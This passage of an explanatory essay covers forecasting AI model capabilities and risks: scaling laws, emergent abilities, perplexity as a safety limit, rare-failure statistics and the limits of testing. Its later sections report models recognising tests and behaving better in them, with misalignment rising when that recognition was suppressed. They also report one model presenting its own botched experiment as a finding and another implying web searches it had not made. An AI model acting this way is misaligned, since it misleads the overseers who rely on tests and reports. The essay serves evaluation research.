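N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. When the model has plenty of training text, the formula gives a loss of about 2.4 for a billion parameters and 2.0 for ten billion, so making a model ten times as large lowers its loss by about 16 per cent. Some of the measured trends continued over more than seven orders of magnitude.

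Kaplan's team also used their measurements to advise developers on how to spend more computing power. With ten times as much, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times as large but training it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. One cause of the disagreement was that the earlier team had not adjusted a training setting to the length of each run. Hoffmann's team fitted this formula, where D is the number of tokens of training text:

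loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

DeepMind already had a model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Using about the same computing power, Hoffmann's team trained one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives losses of 1.99 for the larger model and 1.94 for the smaller one, and the smaller one also did better on most tests of ability. The 2020 team had extended a real pattern to larger models, but part of that pattern came from how they had trained their models.

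Developers can forecast a large model's loss very accurately from smaller models trained by the same method. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. But these forecasts rely on curves fitted to the smaller models' results. Researchers have no equivalent of the ratios that engineers match between a model ship and a full-sized one to make the two comparable, so they cannot be sure how far a curve will continue.

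The 1.69 in Hoffmann's formula is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every word. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data in 2024, fitted the formula again and got 1.82. The losses predicted by the two versions differ by about 0.04 for the model with 70 billion parameters, but by 0.13 for an unlimited model.

### Why abilities can appear suddenly

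The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly while particular abilities change abruptly. If one token in 100,000 depends on doing one kind of sum, and the loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0 when a model learns how, the overall loss falls by only 0.00003. If models learn thousands of skills at different sizes, each skill could appear suddenly and the average would still look smooth.

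In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. On one test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Wei's team called such abilities "emergent", which here refers to a difference between small and large models, not between parts and wholes.

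Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all 50 of its words are right, and the model gets each word right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then:

p⁵⁰

Suppose an answer is 50 words long and scores only if every word is right. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each word right, independently of the others, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting the whole answer right. That chance rises to 8 per cent when accuracy per word is 95 per cent, 36 per cent when it is 98 per cent and 60 per cent when it is 99 per cent. A one-tenth improvement in accuracy per word therefore raises the score from almost nothing to more than half. A short test makes the change look even more abrupt. A model with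 a 0.5 per cent chance on each question would score zero on a 100-question test about 60 per cent of the time, so a tester might think it had no ability.

Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92 per cent of the sudden abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. When they gave GPT-3 credit for getting some digits right, its arithmetic improved gradually.

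This argument explains many sudden jumps, but the jumps still matter. Someone who needs a 50-word computer command can't use one with only 49 correct words. A developer could predict the jump by forecasting p from small models and raising it to the power of 50, but small errors in p become large errors in the score. If the forecast is 0.98, give or take 0.01, the score could be anywhere from 22 to 60 per cent.

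The formula also holds only if the mistakes are independent. A model that got every word right in nine answers out of ten and every word wrong in the tenth would also have a p of 0.90, but it would score 90 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. A developer who knows only the average accuracy per word cannot tell these cases apart.

### How often small models predict test scores

Multiple-choice tests cause a different difficulty because a model's score depends on whether it gives the right option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and the most probable wrong one 0.15, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the small model does.

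Scores on some tasks fall for a while as models grow. In one such task, a model reads about a bet and has to say whether it was worth taking. Larger models increasingly judged the bet by whether the person happened to win, not by the odds. GPT-4 reversed this trend and answered almost every question correctly. A developer who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than smaller models.

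In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on scores and pretraining losses to find out how common such irregularities are. The scores closely followed a linear scaling law only 39 per cent of the time, and apparently harmless changes to how researchers ran an experiment could completely change the trend. Scores that don't follow a straight line may still follow another predictable curve, so more than 39 per cent of cases may be predictable. But a developer who has trained only small models may not know which curve to use.

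Better scoring methods remove some but not all of this irregularity, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the research on such forecasts. One way around the problem is to predict a model's loss from its size, then its score from its loss. The review describes a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that supports the second step. They found that models with the same pretraining data and equal losses have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, design or how they divide text into tokens.

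That condition matters because developers often change their training data between one generation of models and the next. A model trained on more computer code may get better at programming without getting better at predicting newspaper articles. Researchers would then have to measure the relation between loss and ability again on models trained on the new data.

### What prediction error leaves out

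After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the training makes behaviour that earned a high score more likely. The pretraining loss does not reflect this stage, which became much more important after the first scaling laws were published.

The omission began to matter in practice in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using the loss in shared safety limits. AI companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of the measures used in such limits.

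Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

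| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, not the most.

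The gap between 127 and 149 is large. According to Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, only differences between scores are meaningful. When the group launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. If that relation also held for Anthropic's version of the index, 22 points would mean 4.4 doublings, or tasks about 21 times as long.

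Anyone who forecasts ability from pretraining loss alone therefore leaves out a variable, as Parsons did when he tested models of the Turbinia without lowering the air pressure. Forecasts from computing power have a similar weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated.

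In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tries to measure how much progress is not reflected in the loss. He studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, that had been further trained to reason through problems. Among models with equal perplexity, index scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models. A limit on perplexity might also slow progress by less than this suggests, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

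Companies might also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that one could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, which contains the letter, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it is. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be useful alongside other measures.

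### Ten thousand tests and a billion uses

A developer who has trained the large model can test it directly and no longer needs to extrapolate from small ones. But the tests still cover only a tiny share of the ways in which people will use it. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction p of requests, and a tester tries n requests drawn at random from those it will receive. The chance that the tester sees no dangerous answer is:

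(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A model that fails at a rate of 3/n has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through n tests without a failure. A tester who sees no failure in n tests can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 10,000 tests produce no failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 dangerous answers.

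The real number of failures may be far smaller, or even zero, but the tests cannot exclude 300,000. To be equally confident that failures average fewer than one per billion uses, the tester would need three billion tests without a failure, which is more than the number of uses.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three treats every passed test alike, although some may have been close to failing. A language model's answers are partly random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in one test might accept it once in a million tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, account for these near misses by estimating each test request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the request produces the unwanted behaviour. They then study how the highest of these probabilities increases with the number of requests.

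Before extrapolating, they convert each elicitation probability P into a score:

score = −ln(−ln P)

For many distributions, the highest score in a sample rises by about the same amount each time the sample grows tenfold. Equal rises in the score multiply ln P by the same fraction, so the calculation is easy to follow when the probabilities are written as powers of ten.

Suppose that a tester tries 1,000 requests. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶, and the highest is 10⁻⁴·⁵. About one request in 100 is at least as dangerous as the tenth, and about one in 1,000 is as dangerous as the first. For a request ten times as rare, then, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5. If this continues, the worst requests in larger samples will be:

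| Number of requests | Highest chance of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 340 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 79 |

A tester who sent each of the original 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong, but someone who found the worst request among a million could get the behaviour by repeating it about 80 times. Jones and colleagues could forecast several undesirable behaviours, including help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

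Forecasts like these assume that the tester can estimate very small probabilities accurately. For a fixed piece of text, such as the name of a chemical, the tester can calculate them from the network's own probabilities for each token, but for a behaviour that could take many forms, the tester may need a huge number of repeated answers. The forecasts also assume that the highest probabilities keep rising in the same way beyond the sample. In the example, if the exponent shrank by 30 per cent each time instead of 25, the worst of a million requests would succeed once in 35 tries. If it shrank by 20 per cent, that request would succeed once in 200 tries. A rare kind of request, absent from the first thousand, might also follow a different pattern.

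The most doubtful assumption is that the tested requests are a fair sample of the ones people will send. A criminal who keeps rewording a request until it works is not drawing requests at random. Researchers' test sets may also have more exam questions and fewer rambling conversations than ordinary use. Neither the rule of three nor Jones and colleagues' method can correct for a kind of request the testers left out.

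### A model that recognises tests

An unfair sample is particularly hard to avoid when a model can distinguish tests from real use. As Baumann and Starnini point out, a model has the same chance of giving each answer whenever it gets the same prompt, but test prompts are rarely the same as real ones. They may describe an unusually neat moral dilemma or a company with an obviously invented name, and a model can respond to those differences.

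In 2025 Anthropic ran its existing misalignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend, such as deceiving users. The measured rate fell to 0 per cent, an apparent large improvement on earlier models. But Sonnet 4.5 was also much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. Researchers can find a pattern of activity linked to this recognition by taking the network's average activity on prompts that look like tests and subtracting its average activity on prompts that look like real use. The result is a list of numbers called a steering vector, which they can subtract from the network's activity while it answers. When Lindsey's team did this, the measured rate of misalignment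 rose to about 8 per cent.

Changing a network's activity may also disrupt it in other ways, so a careful experimenter would check whether subtracting a random vector of the same size has a similar effect. The method only partly suppressed the recognition, so the rate without any recognition could have been higher than 8 per cent. Tests of this kind put a model in situations where misbehaviour is unusually likely, so the 8 per cent figure does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved with ordinary users.

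More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of the tests it does not recognise and never in those it does. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate is:

0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent

As the model gets better at recognising tests, its failure rate in tests approaches zero, whatever it does elsewhere. Ten thousand passes would then provide almost no evidence about its behaviour in situations that don't look like tests, although the rule of three would still appear to limit its failure rate to 3 in 10,000.

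Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. In 2015 American regulators announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose, and someone could find it by reading the code. A language model can also learn during training to behave differently when tested, even if nobody intended it, and nobody can read its weights as they would read code.

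### Equal scores, unequal work

Tests of ability can also be unrepresentative even when the model behaves the same way in them as in ordinary use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, may be a poor guide to real work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for particular benchmarks. Many benchmarks are also designed to show differences between new and old models rather than between models and people.

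To get closer to real work, Hong and colleagues gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

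One of the failures shows how a model can do most of a job and still spoil it. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about what the other models could do. A benchmark that graded only its code might have given it a high score.

Hong (2026) describes the next round, held in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra…?* This time GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task.

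An overall index can hide differences between skills because it is an average. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The software engineering scores are more useful for choosing a model to write code, and neither comparison may help much in choosing one for graphic design.

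The 17-point gap is itself a local observation, because it comes from one research group's work and the October round covered only five kinds of task. If the gap between two models typically varied by 15 points from one kind of task to another, the average over five kinds would be uncertain by about 7 points. The 17-point gap would then probably be real for work like Epoch's, but another employer might find a much smaller gap or find the other model ahead.

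Epoch's selection of tasks also makes models look worse than they are. Before the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that job. Removing each task once a model masters it makes sense in a test meant to find what models still cannot do, but it leaves only tasks that models fail, even if models end up doing nearly all of the work.

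### Tests taken from real conversations

Taking tests from real use can make them more representative. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI took conversations that people had had with ChatGPT, removed identifying details and the last answer from each, and had a new model write its own answer. Because these prompts come from real use, a model is less likely to treat them as tests. Using this method, the researchers found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for something.

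Conversations with an old model are an imperfect sample of those a new model will have. The user's later messages respond to what the old model wrote, and a different model might have taken the conversation elsewhere. The problem is greater for agents, since an agent's first action can change the files and websites it deals with next. People also find new uses for a better model, which don't appear in records of the old one.

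A company could find out how much these limits matter by publishing a forecast for each kind of bad behaviour before it releases a model, then examining a random sample of conversations afterwards. If the forecast were one case in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 100,000 should contain about 10 cases, and usually between 4 and 16. Thirty cases would show that the tests had been misleading. A forecast of one in a hundred million would be much harder to check, because even ten million conversations would probably contain no cases.
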